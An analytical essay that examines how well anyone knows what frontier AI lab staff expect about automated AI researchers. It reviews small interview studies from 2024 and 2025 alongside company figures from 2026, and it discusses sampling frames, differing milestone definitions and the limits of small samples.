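# What frontier lab staff expect about automated AI researchers, and how well we know it

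## What it would take to know what lab staff expect

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models: by most counts, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They want AI to take over more and more of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new models. An automated AI researcher, in the full sense, is a system that can do a human researcher's whole job, including choosing what to study. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of lab staff, academics, officials and forecasters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Such systems might design better successors, which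 would design better ones in turn, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement.

Many people treat the expectations of lab staff as evidence about when AI research will be automated. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that people with inside information have long been "shouting from the rooftops" that little time is left. Insiders do have some advantage, because they use new models before the public does. Toner and colleagues credit them with "front-row seats" but warn that subjective impressions sometimes mislead. To judge whether lab staff are right, we first need to know how many of the people who now work at frontier labs expect automated AI researchers by 2028, how many by 2035, and how many never.

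Nobody knows what frontier lab staff expect, because no published survey draws a random sample of them. The available evidence comes from small interview studies, one company's polls of its own staff, anonymous polls and public statements, each of which reaches a different part of the workforce.

### Who counts as lab staff

A survey draws its respondents from a list called a sampling frame. Only the labs have complete lists of their employees, so outsiders have to find respondents in other ways. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* through literature searches, conference workshops and personal referrals. They invited 182 and interviewed 25, seven of whom worked at a frontier lab at the time.

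Learning what lab staff expect would take access to them and an agreed questionnaire, and both are missing. It would not take a large number of respondents. If 400 people drawn at random all answered, the estimated share who expect some milestone by some date would be within about five percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. The same formula gives a margin of 37 points for seven people, even if they were drawn at random. Chan and colleagues recommend regular staff surveys on a related matter, how much researchers use AI and how much faster it makes them, and list question design among the remaining tasks.

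Even if the companies opened their lists, someone would still have to decide who belongs on them. Toner and colleagues divide the core of AI R&D between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, watch the training runs and fix what breaks. The companies also employ people who raise money, hire, buy hardware, sell the product or deal with governments. An engineer who has handed most of her coding to AI may well expect something different from a scientist whose main contribution is judgement, and their answers would tell us little about what the sales team expects.

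The choice of whom to poll can change the result a lot. Technical departments make up 56% of Anthropic's headcount, down from 61% a year earlier, according to the Russian site The Geek's *ИИ меняет рынок труда*. If 70% of technical staff and 40% of everyone else expected an automated AI researcher by 2030 (both shares are invented), a poll of technical staff would find 70% and a poll of the whole company 57%. Either figure could fairly be described as what Anthropic staff expect.

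The workforce also changes between polls. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. The Geek puts the juniors' share of new technical hires at 9%, down from 27%. If senior people hold different views from juniors, the company average can shift without anyone changing their mind.

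Google DeepMind is one part of Google, and most people at Meta do not build AI models, so a pollster who surveys several firms has to decide which employees at each one count as lab staff. The pollster then has to decide how to weight the answers. If every employee counts equally, the largest firm dominates the result. Weighting the firms equally instead gives a person at a small lab more influence than a person at a big one. Neither choice is neutral, so the pollster can only state which one was used and also report each firm's results separately.

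Some of the evidence comes from people who have left the labs. Field and colleagues list four former lab researchers separately from the seven current ones, but other sources mix the two groups. The nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the only one from Anthropic is a former employee, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Former staff can be useful witnesses because they may speak more freely and their salary no longer depends on the company. But what they know about unreleased models is out of date within months, and some of them left because of what they expected, which makes them a poor guide to what the colleagues who stayed expect.

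Even with a perfect list, a survey would show only what staff expected when they answered. In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. According to thezvi, this finding moved "many towards shorter timelines". Answers given before and after such a report shouldn't be averaged together.

### Four milestones that share a name

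"AI will automate AI research" can refer to at least four different events. In rough order of difficulty they are as follows.

The easiest is AI writing most of the code. This has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to prospectus figures collected in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But code is only part of research. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI R&D on a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. A lab could automate most of the engineering and still depend on people for all the other tasks.

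AI replacing an entry-level researcher comes next, and it can mean either that AI can do a junior's tasks or that the company no longer needs the junior. Chan and colleagues cite qualitative reports that current tools can perform some of these tasks, which is a weaker claim than either. Hiring data are relevant to the second meaning, and Toner and colleagues suggest watching for companies that drop entry-level research engineers in favour of research scientists. Anthropic's shrinking share of junior hires looks like a step in that direction, but a company might also hire fewer juniors because it has no time to train them.

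An automated AI researcher in the full sense, one that can do a researcher's whole job, is a harder milestone still. Definitions vary a lot even here. Field and colleagues quote a strict definition, AI that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. But they gave their interviewees a looser one, AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, to avoid leading them towards a particular scenario. As a result, someone could reasonably answer that the looser milestone has already been reached.

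In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, split the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves. The strict definition leaves open whether "the whole job" requires a 5 on every task or whether a 4 is enough, so two researchers could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether an automated researcher exists yet.

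The last milestone is AI building its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "We are not there yet". AI would have to fill every role at once, including allocating computing power and running the clusters, as well as doing research. A lab might have a system that could build the next model alone but keep people in charge of it, out of caution or because the law required it. Forecasters could therefore give different dates for the milestone, depending on whether they mean when a system could do this or when a lab lets it.

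A forecast for one of these milestones can't be converted into a forecast for another, because much of the disagreement is about the size of the gaps between them. Toner and colleagues found workshop participants talking past one another for this reason, and described the competing views. In one, each automated task speeds up the automation of the rest, so the step from a full AI researcher to a successor it builds itself might take months. In another, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the whole process, however fast the others become. In a third, people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. Someone who holds the third view can expect that by 2030 AI will master everything a researcher does today, and still expect human researchers to be busy in 2050.

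### One respondent, four dates

The table shows the answers of an invented research engineer at a frontier lab in November 2026. Each entry is her probability that a milestone will have arrived by the end of a given year.

| Milestone | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most code at her lab | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2025, already past |
| AI replaces an entry-level researcher | 60% | 80% | 92% | 2028 |
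| AI does a full researcher's job | 25% | 50% | 70% | end of 2030 |
| AI builds its successor with no human involved | 10% | 25% | 50% | end of 2035 |

Four interviewers ask her when AI will automate AI research, each with a different row in mind. She answers 2025, 2028, 2030 and 2035, though her beliefs haven't changed between interviews. If four colleagues had given those answers, a reader would conclude that the lab was deeply divided. A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Two people who both say "2030" seem to agree, even when one means that AI will replace junior staff and the other means that a model will build its successor alone.

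Each row of the table is a timeline, a set of probabilities for when one stated milestone will be reached. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. It is a useful summary, but it omits most of the information in the timeline. In the row for a full researcher's job, our engineer gives a 25% chance by 2028, so she can truthfully say either that it could well happen by then or that it probably won't. She also puts 30% on a date after 2035 or on never, which the headline "Lab engineer expects automated researchers in 2030" would leave out. Reporting an average date would not fix this, because the average is undefined if "never" has any probability.

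The loss is worse for a group. Suppose eleven staff give their median dates, and six answer 2028 while five answer 2045. The group's median is 2028. If one of the six switches to 2045, the group's median jumps to 2045, although the other ten have not changed their minds. Such a split is plausible. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views tended to fall into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier.

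Averaging people's probabilities avoids the sudden jump but hides how much they disagree. Suppose half the staff at one lab are certain that automated researchers will arrive by 2030 and the other half are certain that they won't, while everyone at a second lab puts the probability at 50%. The average is 50% at both labs, even though only the first lab's staff disagree. To distinguish the two cases, a survey has to ask each respondent for several probabilities and publish the spread of answers, which almost no source on lab staff does.

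### Four tests for an insider view

An insider view is a forecast that most lab staff share and that differs from what informed outsiders expect. A claim to have found one should pass four tests.

1. Staff answer the same question. That means one milestone, defined in the same words and asked about at about the same time, with answers in the same form. Opinions about coding tools, or about how much of one's own job AI will do, don't count as forecasts of an automated AI researcher, even if they point the same way.

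2. Staff differ less among themselves than they differ from outsiders. If half of them give dates between 2028 and 2032 while outsiders centre on 2040, working at a lab goes with a distinct forecast. If the middle half of staff runs from 2028 to 2045, and the two groups' medians are only four years apart, then knowing where someone works says little about what they expect. The outsiders also have to be people who follow the field, such as academic researchers or experienced forecasters. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compare Anthropic staff with US adults in general, and a gap of that kind could reflect nothing more than attention to AI.

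3. The pattern holds across firms and roles. A forecast common at Anthropic and rare at Meta would be a company's view. One that research engineers share and research scientists reject would be the view of a profession, or perhaps of people whose own tasks AI happens to do well.

4. The pattern survives a plausible correction for selection. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people heard from differ systematically from the people not heard from, and staff who expect dramatic change soon may be readier to talk about it. The word "plausible" limits the test in both directions. Almost any finding collapses if everyone who stayed silent disagrees with everyone who spoke, so a correction needs a reason behind it. Palisade supplies one for its own interviews, where it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

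## The 2024 interviews by Epoch AI and Forethought

Two small interview studies from 2024 are among the earliest attempts to ask AI researchers in detail about the automation of their own work. Eight of the thirteen interviews were with current or former staff of large AI companies. Epoch AI asked which parts of the work AI would take over within five years. The interviewers in the other study, which the research organisation Forethought published, asked how much faster AI would improve if it already did all of the work. Neither group asked when an automated AI researcher would arrive.

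### Eight interviews about the next five years

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers. The UK government's AI Safety Institute paid for the study. Owen invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, or had similar experience, and had worked on better training methods, improving models after training, or building large models. He found them through their publications, his professional contacts and referrals.

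Only three of the eight interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industry labs. Two others worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Owen doesn't say how many of the three had already left their labs.

He asked which of their own tasks AI might automate in the next five years, and then sorted the answers into three outlooks.

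Two pessimistic participants expected coding assistants to keep improving but to have only a modest effect on research. One of them called a 20 to 50% productivity gain from working alongside an AI "pretty optimistic", but did not think this limit applied to AI that could replace a researcher's labour.

Four interviewees were somewhat optimistic. They described better versions of tools like Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and expected a real speed-up in coding. But they thought AI would fully automate few of their tasks.

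The other two were extremely optimistic. They said that in five years, a researcher would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent would write the code and run it. One of them thought the model might also manage the next training run. Based on how they said they spent their time, Owen judged that this could automate at least half of their work. People would still do most of the planning and interpret the results, so such an agent would fall short of a fully automated AI researcher.

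Most participants stressed that they had little confidence in these predictions and were describing the scenario they thought most likely. Someone in the middle group might therefore have given the extreme optimists' scenario a 5% or a 40% chance.

They agreed much more about which work would be automated first. All eight expected automation to centre on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, with people still doing most of the work of forming hypotheses and analysing results. Engineering took up much of their time. Choosing a research direction was quick but crucial, and it required reasoning about situations that no training data covers. Four participants worried about reliability, because checking an unreliable AI's work can use up the time it saves. Three thought that agents might need too much computing power. One doubted that handing over the coding would help at all, since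 researchers who write the code themselves see every decision in it and can trace a fault later. Owen concludes that researchers differ widely on when AI will overcome the hard problems, but much less on what those problems are.

### The two test tasks

Owen also showed his participants two tasks from tests then under development. Both were beyond the AI systems of the time.

The first task is to replace the attention mechanism in a language model's code with a sparse one, train the model a little further and measure how well it performs. Attention is the part of a model that compares each piece of a text with the others, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention saves work by skipping most of these comparisons. The task represents a common kind of research, in which someone has a well-defined idea and needs to build and test it. One participant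 had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

The second task is to find and fix an error in code that uses CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A chip can run several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. If one stream reads data before another has finished writing it, the result can be wrong on some runs and right on others, which makes the error hard to find.

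Five of the eight interviewees said that an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would significantly speed up AI R&D, and six said the same of an agent that could debug. Six expected at least one of these agents to substantially affect their own work, for example by automating at least half of their hours. One estimated that an agent that could carry out experiments would save 60% of working time. Another said that debugging, broadly defined, made up about 70% of time spent coding.

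Hours saved can be converted into a speed-up. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and a person does the rest at the old pace, the work goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is 2.5 times at 60%. The speed-up can't go higher until AI takes over some of the remaining work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. One participant warned that hours saved could mislead in either direction, because the effect would vary so much from task to task.

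The two doubters objected that real research depends on harder and more open-ended problems. One said the first task would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and that the debugging worth automating is for code that runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. They were also the two who were pessimistic about the next five years. Owen points out that they may have expected the same progress in AI as everyone else but thought it would be less useful to them.

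Supporting the test tasks did not mean expecting AI to complete them soon. In a shorter account of the study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen reports that six of the eight participants doubted that AI would reach this level in the near future. Six had also said that such agents would matter a great deal, so at least four must have held both views. In effect, those four had identified success on the test tasks as evidence that should change their minds.

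### Whether the lab researchers were the optimists

Owen's report doesn't show which outlooks came from people at labs. He quotes participants under the labels P1 to P8 but gives their employers only as totals. The two appendices contain quotations about daily work and the interview questions, and neither links a label to an employer. A few quotations contain hints, such as P5's comments about trouble in large computing clusters and P4's description of a big spreadsheet of planned experiments. But open-source teams train large models too, so these hints don't establish who worked at a lab.

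The totals show only that the three participants from large labs weren't all extremely optimistic or all pessimistic, since each of those groups had two members. That leaves eight possible ways to divide the three among the outlooks. For example, all three could have been in the middle group, or two could have been extreme optimists and one a pessimist. So we can't determine from the study whether people at labs expected more automation than other researchers did in 2024, let alone whether they shared an insider view.

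### What 900 times the labour would do

The second set of interviews took place in March 2024, and Forethought published the report on them, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a year later. The five interviewees were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and the report doesn't separate the two groups.

The interviewers asked each interviewee to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills as that employee but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies. The interviewers then asked how long the company would take to make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. Some interviewees answered for other periods instead. The last column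 of the table divides the normal time by the time in the scenario.

| Researcher | Normal time | Time in the scenario | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
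| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as progress "between 2 and 20 times faster", and stresses how unsure the researchers were. But the lowest answer was 1.5, and only one researcher gave 20. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over time, while Researcher 4 expected a burst of quick gains followed by a much slower pace.

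All these figures are far below 900, mainly because experiments take computing time no matter how fast anyone thinks. One researcher said experiments were already waiting for computers. The extra thinking would help a company choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. Estimates varied widely here too. One interviewee thought eliminating bugs would make experiments 5% faster, and two others said two to five times faster. The answers may not have been fully independent, because at least one interviewee learned during the conversation that others had also named computing power as the bottleneck.

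The interviewers stipulated that AI had already replaced the staff, and asked what would follow. The answers are therefore estimates of how abruptly things would change after automation, not forecasts of when automation will happen. Someone who expects it in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2070 could both answer "ten times". On Researcher 3's numbers, three years of automated research would produce sixty years of progress. On Researcher 1's numbers, the first two years would produce three years of progress.

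Forethought also warns that the interviewers approached people through their own professional networks, and that the views are "most representative of researchers who expect AI progress to be relatively quick". The interviewees probably had short timelines, though the interviewers didn't ask for them. People who expect fast progress may well expect automation to have larger effects too, so the whole range could be too high for lab researchers in general.

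### How the 2024 outlooks compare with late 2026

Owen's five years run until August 2029, so less than half of that time had passed by November 2026. But the companies' own measurements allow an early check.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its work. According to these figures, Claude writes over 90% of the company's new code and "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A task that Claude leads would score a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means people still supervise and approve the work. Anthropic adds that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

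OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents at the company finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so about two thirds of these longer tasks still needed a person to step in or failed outright.

Agents are also doing more work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By November the figure was 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues count agent workdays per workday of human labour, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) counts them per researcher per calendar day, so the two numbers may not be directly comparable.

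Each company reported its own figures and chose what to measure. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to hand over only the tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. A count of agent workdays is even weaker evidence, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

One outside assessment, by METR, depends on company data. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing its staff, and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered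 most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

On these figures, Owen's two pessimists already look wrong. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and one pessimist had expected AI used this way to raise a researcher's productivity by at most 20 to 50%. A company's speed of progress is different from one researcher's productivity, but it would be odd for a company's progress to double in speed if AI had done little for its researchers' productivity.

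OpenAI's staff also seem to value their agents more than that ceiling suggests. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this answer implies that 60% of the team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, a gain of about 67% per person. This is a rough inference from a hypothetical trade, and people may overvalue tools they enjoy.

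The extreme optimists' predictions have been the most accurate so far. An agent that "leads" a task does roughly what they described, although agents lead only about a quarter of the work at Anthropic. Their idea that a model might manage a training run has partly come true at OpenAI, where agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks researchers give them but only 35% of launches.

The middle group is harder to score. They expected AI to fully automate few tasks, which is still literally true. But they were picturing better assistants, and the share of AI-led work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that even the literal forecast may not hold until 2029. These results don't show whether lab researchers forecast better than the others, because we don't know which outlooks were theirs.

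The one prediction all eight shared has held up only in part. They were right that people would keep coming up with the ideas for longer. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

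But the participants had also expected analysis to take longer to automate than engineering. OpenAI's agents now succeed at 58% of analytical tasks, 43% of tasks that involve building research infrastructure, and 25% of tasks that involve code for running and serving finished models, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Researchers may be giving agents the easy analysis, so these figures cast doubt on the prediction but don't refute it.

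The worry about checking AI's work has proved well founded. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026. Debugging, though, seems to have gone much as the majority hoped. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI's researchers ask one another for troubleshooting help less often than before, and that one team has closed its staffed support sessions.

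In Forethought's 2024 interviews, Researcher 1 estimated that complete automation, with 900 times the labour, would deliver three years of progress in two. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace of progress has already doubled, a larger speedup, with people still directing the work. METR's measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, so the true acceleration could be smaller. If the doubling is real, though, the low end of the 2024 range underestimated how much AI could speed up research well before replacing the researchers.

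## The 2025 interviews across labs and universities

Neither set of 2024 interviews could show whether people at labs expect more automation than other researchers do. Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, came closer because they grouped the answers by workplace. They spoke to seven current and four former lab researchers, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. They reported in a March 2026 paper that most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

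### How the interviews worked

Field and colleagues interviewed about one in seven of the people they invited. They deliberately included contrarians, and they ended each interview by asking who else might see things differently or had thought hard about the subject. This method works well for collecting arguments but poorly for estimating how many people hold them, and they make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

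Because the study defined research-automating AI loosely, participants weren't all picturing a fully automated AI researcher. The interviewer worked from fourteen core questions. An early one asked how participants expected AI to accelerate AI R&D in the coming years, which assumes that it will. Another asked them to compare their expectations with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from doing research tasks under human direction to improving itself faster than people can follow, within one year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that experts' answers can change substantially with the framing of a question. A dramatic scenario might lead some people to take rapid change more seriously and others to argue against it.

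None of the fourteen questions asked for a date or a probability, so the study reports no distribution of dates for lab researchers or anyone else.

A few participants came close to giving dates anyway. Participant 1, who worked at a frontier lab, assumed for planning purposes that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time would double every four months, and thought that reaching 40-hour tasks might take five more doublings. That would take twenty months, until roughly spring 2027, but a system that completes half of its week-long tasks is still far from one that can do a researcher's whole job. Participant 17, a PhD student at Stanford, expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining models "within the next one or two years", but was also among those who doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas.

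The first author alone developed the categories for sorting the answers, with no second coder as a check. Anthropic's model Claude helped classify the participants' positions. Field and colleagues publish an example of the instructions it received, for the question of whether labs will release models that automate research. Claude had to extract relevant quotations, choose a code from 0 to 3 and state how explicit the evidence was.

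The instructions also gave Claude each participant's type of employer. Field and colleagues adapted similar instructions for their other charts, so Claude probably had this information when it classified who saw a clear path. If it was biased towards reading lab researchers as optimistic, it could have interpreted ambiguous answers that way and made the divide look wider than it was. Running the classification again without the employers would test this. But the researchers promised in the consent script to delete even the anonymised transcripts once the work was complete, so the test may no longer be possible.

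### Who saw a clear path

The main evidence for the divide is a chart that groups 22 of the 25 participants by whether they saw a clear path to AI that automates research, major obstacles, or too many unknowns to judge. It includes six of the seven lab researchers and seven of the nine academics. Most of these lab researchers saw a clear path, while the academics were spread across all three groups. The four former lab researchers had mixed views. Participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry mostly saw major obstacles, so the lab researchers differed from researchers at other companies as well as from academics.

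With groups this small, a large difference can easily be luck. The paper's text gives no breakdown, so the counts in this example are invented. If five of the six lab researchers and three of the seven academics saw a clear path, randomly assigning the same thirteen answers would give the lab group at least five of the eight "clear path" answers about 18% of the time. If all six lab researchers and three academics saw a clear path, the lab group would get six of the nine "clear path" answers by chance about 5% of the time.

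Where participants worked did not fully predict their opinions. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the same interviews, Field (2026) counts 21 people who gave a clear answer, one fewer than the chart shows. Twelve of them expected AI to match human AI researchers if current scaling trends continued. Only seven participants worked at frontier labs, so at least five of the twelve did not. Participant 13, a professor, gave one of the clearest statements of the optimistic view, imagining AI searching through the huge number of choices involved in training a model and continually improving the results. The professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

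Optimists and sceptics agreed more about where any obstacles would be. As in Owen's interviews, many participants (fifteen) thought that coming up with ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. Two of them thought the hard part would be validation, because an AI can easily produce a thousand ideas but would have to recognise the few good ones. Participant 17 said this might be hard to learn because most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

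### Doubts inside the labs

People who see a clear path to automated research can still doubt that it leads to an explosion. Participant 6, a frontier lab researcher, objected to an "all or nothing view" in which nothing happens until somebody suddenly gets self-improvement to work. They expected gradual change and compared research-automating AI to an increase in the supply of labour. Participant 6 also thought academics were "less clued in" than many politicians or members of the public, so these doubts did not reflect agreement with academic sceptics.

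Participant 4, also at a frontier lab, thought that AI might cross a threshold such as automated research and that this might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". The participant also expected labs to gain more from selling AI to experts in other fields than from trying to automate those fields themselves.

Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed doubt about explosive growth. All sixteen could be among the eighteen who didn't work at frontier labs, so we can't infer from this count how common such doubts were among lab researchers. Twelve participants expected scaling to produce AI that matches human researchers. Since twelve and sixteen add up to 28, at least three of the 25 must have expected researcher-level AI while expressing some doubt about explosive growth.

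Expressing doubt at some point in a long conversation is a weak form of disagreement, and only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Of the 25 participants, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their answers show how bad they thought it could be, and perhaps how soon we should prepare, but not how likely they thought it was, because a person can worry a great deal about something that has a 10% chance of happening.

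### What seven people can show

Suppose, generously, that all seven lab researchers had agreed about something. How many of their colleagues would we then expect to agree?

If seven lab researchers drawn at random all held a view, that would be compatible with anywhere from about 59% to 100% of all lab researchers holding it. When a share *p* of all lab researchers holds the view, the chance that all seven do is *p*⁷, which is 1 in 128 if *p* is half and 2.5% if *p* is about 59%. Statisticians conventionally put the lower end of a 95% interval at that 2.5% point, leaving 2.5% for errors in each direction. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't help here because it gives zero whenever everyone in a sample agrees.

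With one dissenter among the seven, the lower limit falls to about 42%, so the view might not be the majority's. If all six lab researchers on the clear-path chart agreed, the lower limit would be 54%, but Field and colleagues say only that these researchers "predominantly" saw a clear path.

The only finding reported for every participant at a frontier company is that recursive self-improvement was a regular topic of discussion at work. That is informative about workplace culture, but people can regularly discuss a possibility without expecting it to happen. Participant 7 said these discussions happen even among people in the labs who are "not believers in AGI".

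All these limits account only for chance variation in a random sample, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers followed referrals, looked for dissenters and could interview only those willing to talk, so the true share could be lower than 59% even if all seven had agreed. The search for dissenters might equally have made lab researchers look more divided than they are.

Participants said that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think as they did, which gives some indirect evidence about people who weren't interviewed. I wouldn't give these reports much weight, because people talk most to colleagues on their own team, and an employee who thinks the idea of automated AI researchers is silly may not say so.

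### Why labs and universities might disagree

Participants offered four explanations for the divide, and each has different implications for how much weight lab researchers' views deserve.

The first is that believers join labs. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun, who talks to lab researchers off the record. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley had told her that about half of their cohort were finishing early to take jobs at AI labs. Sun thinks many people make this move because they expect AI to leave anyone without a financial stake in it powerless. Her evidence is second-hand and covers one cohort, and the salaries would tempt sceptics too. But if believers sort themselves into labs, we learn little from agreement among lab staff, because they would have agreed before they saw anything inside. The same sorting may happen earlier, when people enter the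 field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about AI.

Lab staff also see progress first-hand. Participant 10 said people inside the labs remember objections from two and four years earlier that "just turned out to be false". If this experience is the main cause of the difference in views, outsiders should move towards the lab view. Toner and colleagues report that private conversations confirmed that the labs use AI heavily in their research and that this was "not merely marketing hype". But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor argued in December 2024 that insiders have an advantage of a few months at most, which matters little for a forecast about the next three years.

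That advantage could grow if labs keep their most capable models for internal use, as ten of the twenty participants who took a clear position on the question expected. Remembering past objections that failed is a different kind of advantage. It is riskier to rely on, because people who have only seen a trend continue may be slow to notice when it stops.

A third explanation is that companies gain from hype. Narayanan and his co-authors, quoted on Willison's blog (2024), say insiders have a commercial incentive to make certain claims and "a track record of doing so". Deliberate exaggeration explains these answers poorly, though, because the interviews were anonymous and investors would not know who had said what. Sincere bias is harder to rule out, because someone whose shares will become very valuable if AI automates research has a reason to find the arguments convincing.

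Finally, academics may be penalised for raising the subject. Participant 18 said that raising it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and Participant 7 mentioned fears of losing funding. Participant 13 described scepticism as part of academic culture, where a person who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. If these pressures explain the divide, we should discount the academics' doubts. But the academics also spoke anonymously, and they still saw more obstacles than lab researchers did. The pressures would therefore have to discourage academics from even thinking about the subject. This is possible, since Participant 17 doubted that most AI researchers ever think about it.

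The mixed views of the four former lab researchers fit almost any of the explanations, so they are a weak test, even though these researchers had seen the work from inside and no longer drew a salary for it. They may have had doubts that led them to leave, lost touch with recent progress, or felt freer to speak.

Participant 12, a professor in China, described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and profit, with little interest in an intelligence explosion. Those companies also build advanced models and need investors. If the professor is right, neither closeness to the technology nor commercial pressure is enough to produce the views common in Silicon Valley. However, this is one academic's impression of an entire industry.

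### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Further progress in AI might not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid automation and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. When an AI system fails, the first group sees a fixable software problem and the second sees a lasting bottleneck. Finding out why they disagree would require studying the people over time as well as the technology.

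The table gives what we should expect to find if each explanation were the main cause.

| Main cause | Future lab staff before they join | The same people a year after joining | Private answers compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers join labs | Already more optimistic than their classmates | Little change | Much the same |
| Staff see progress first-hand | Similar to their classmates | More optimistic | Much the same |
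| Companies gain from hype | Similar to their classmates | More optimistic in public | Lab staff more doubtful in private |
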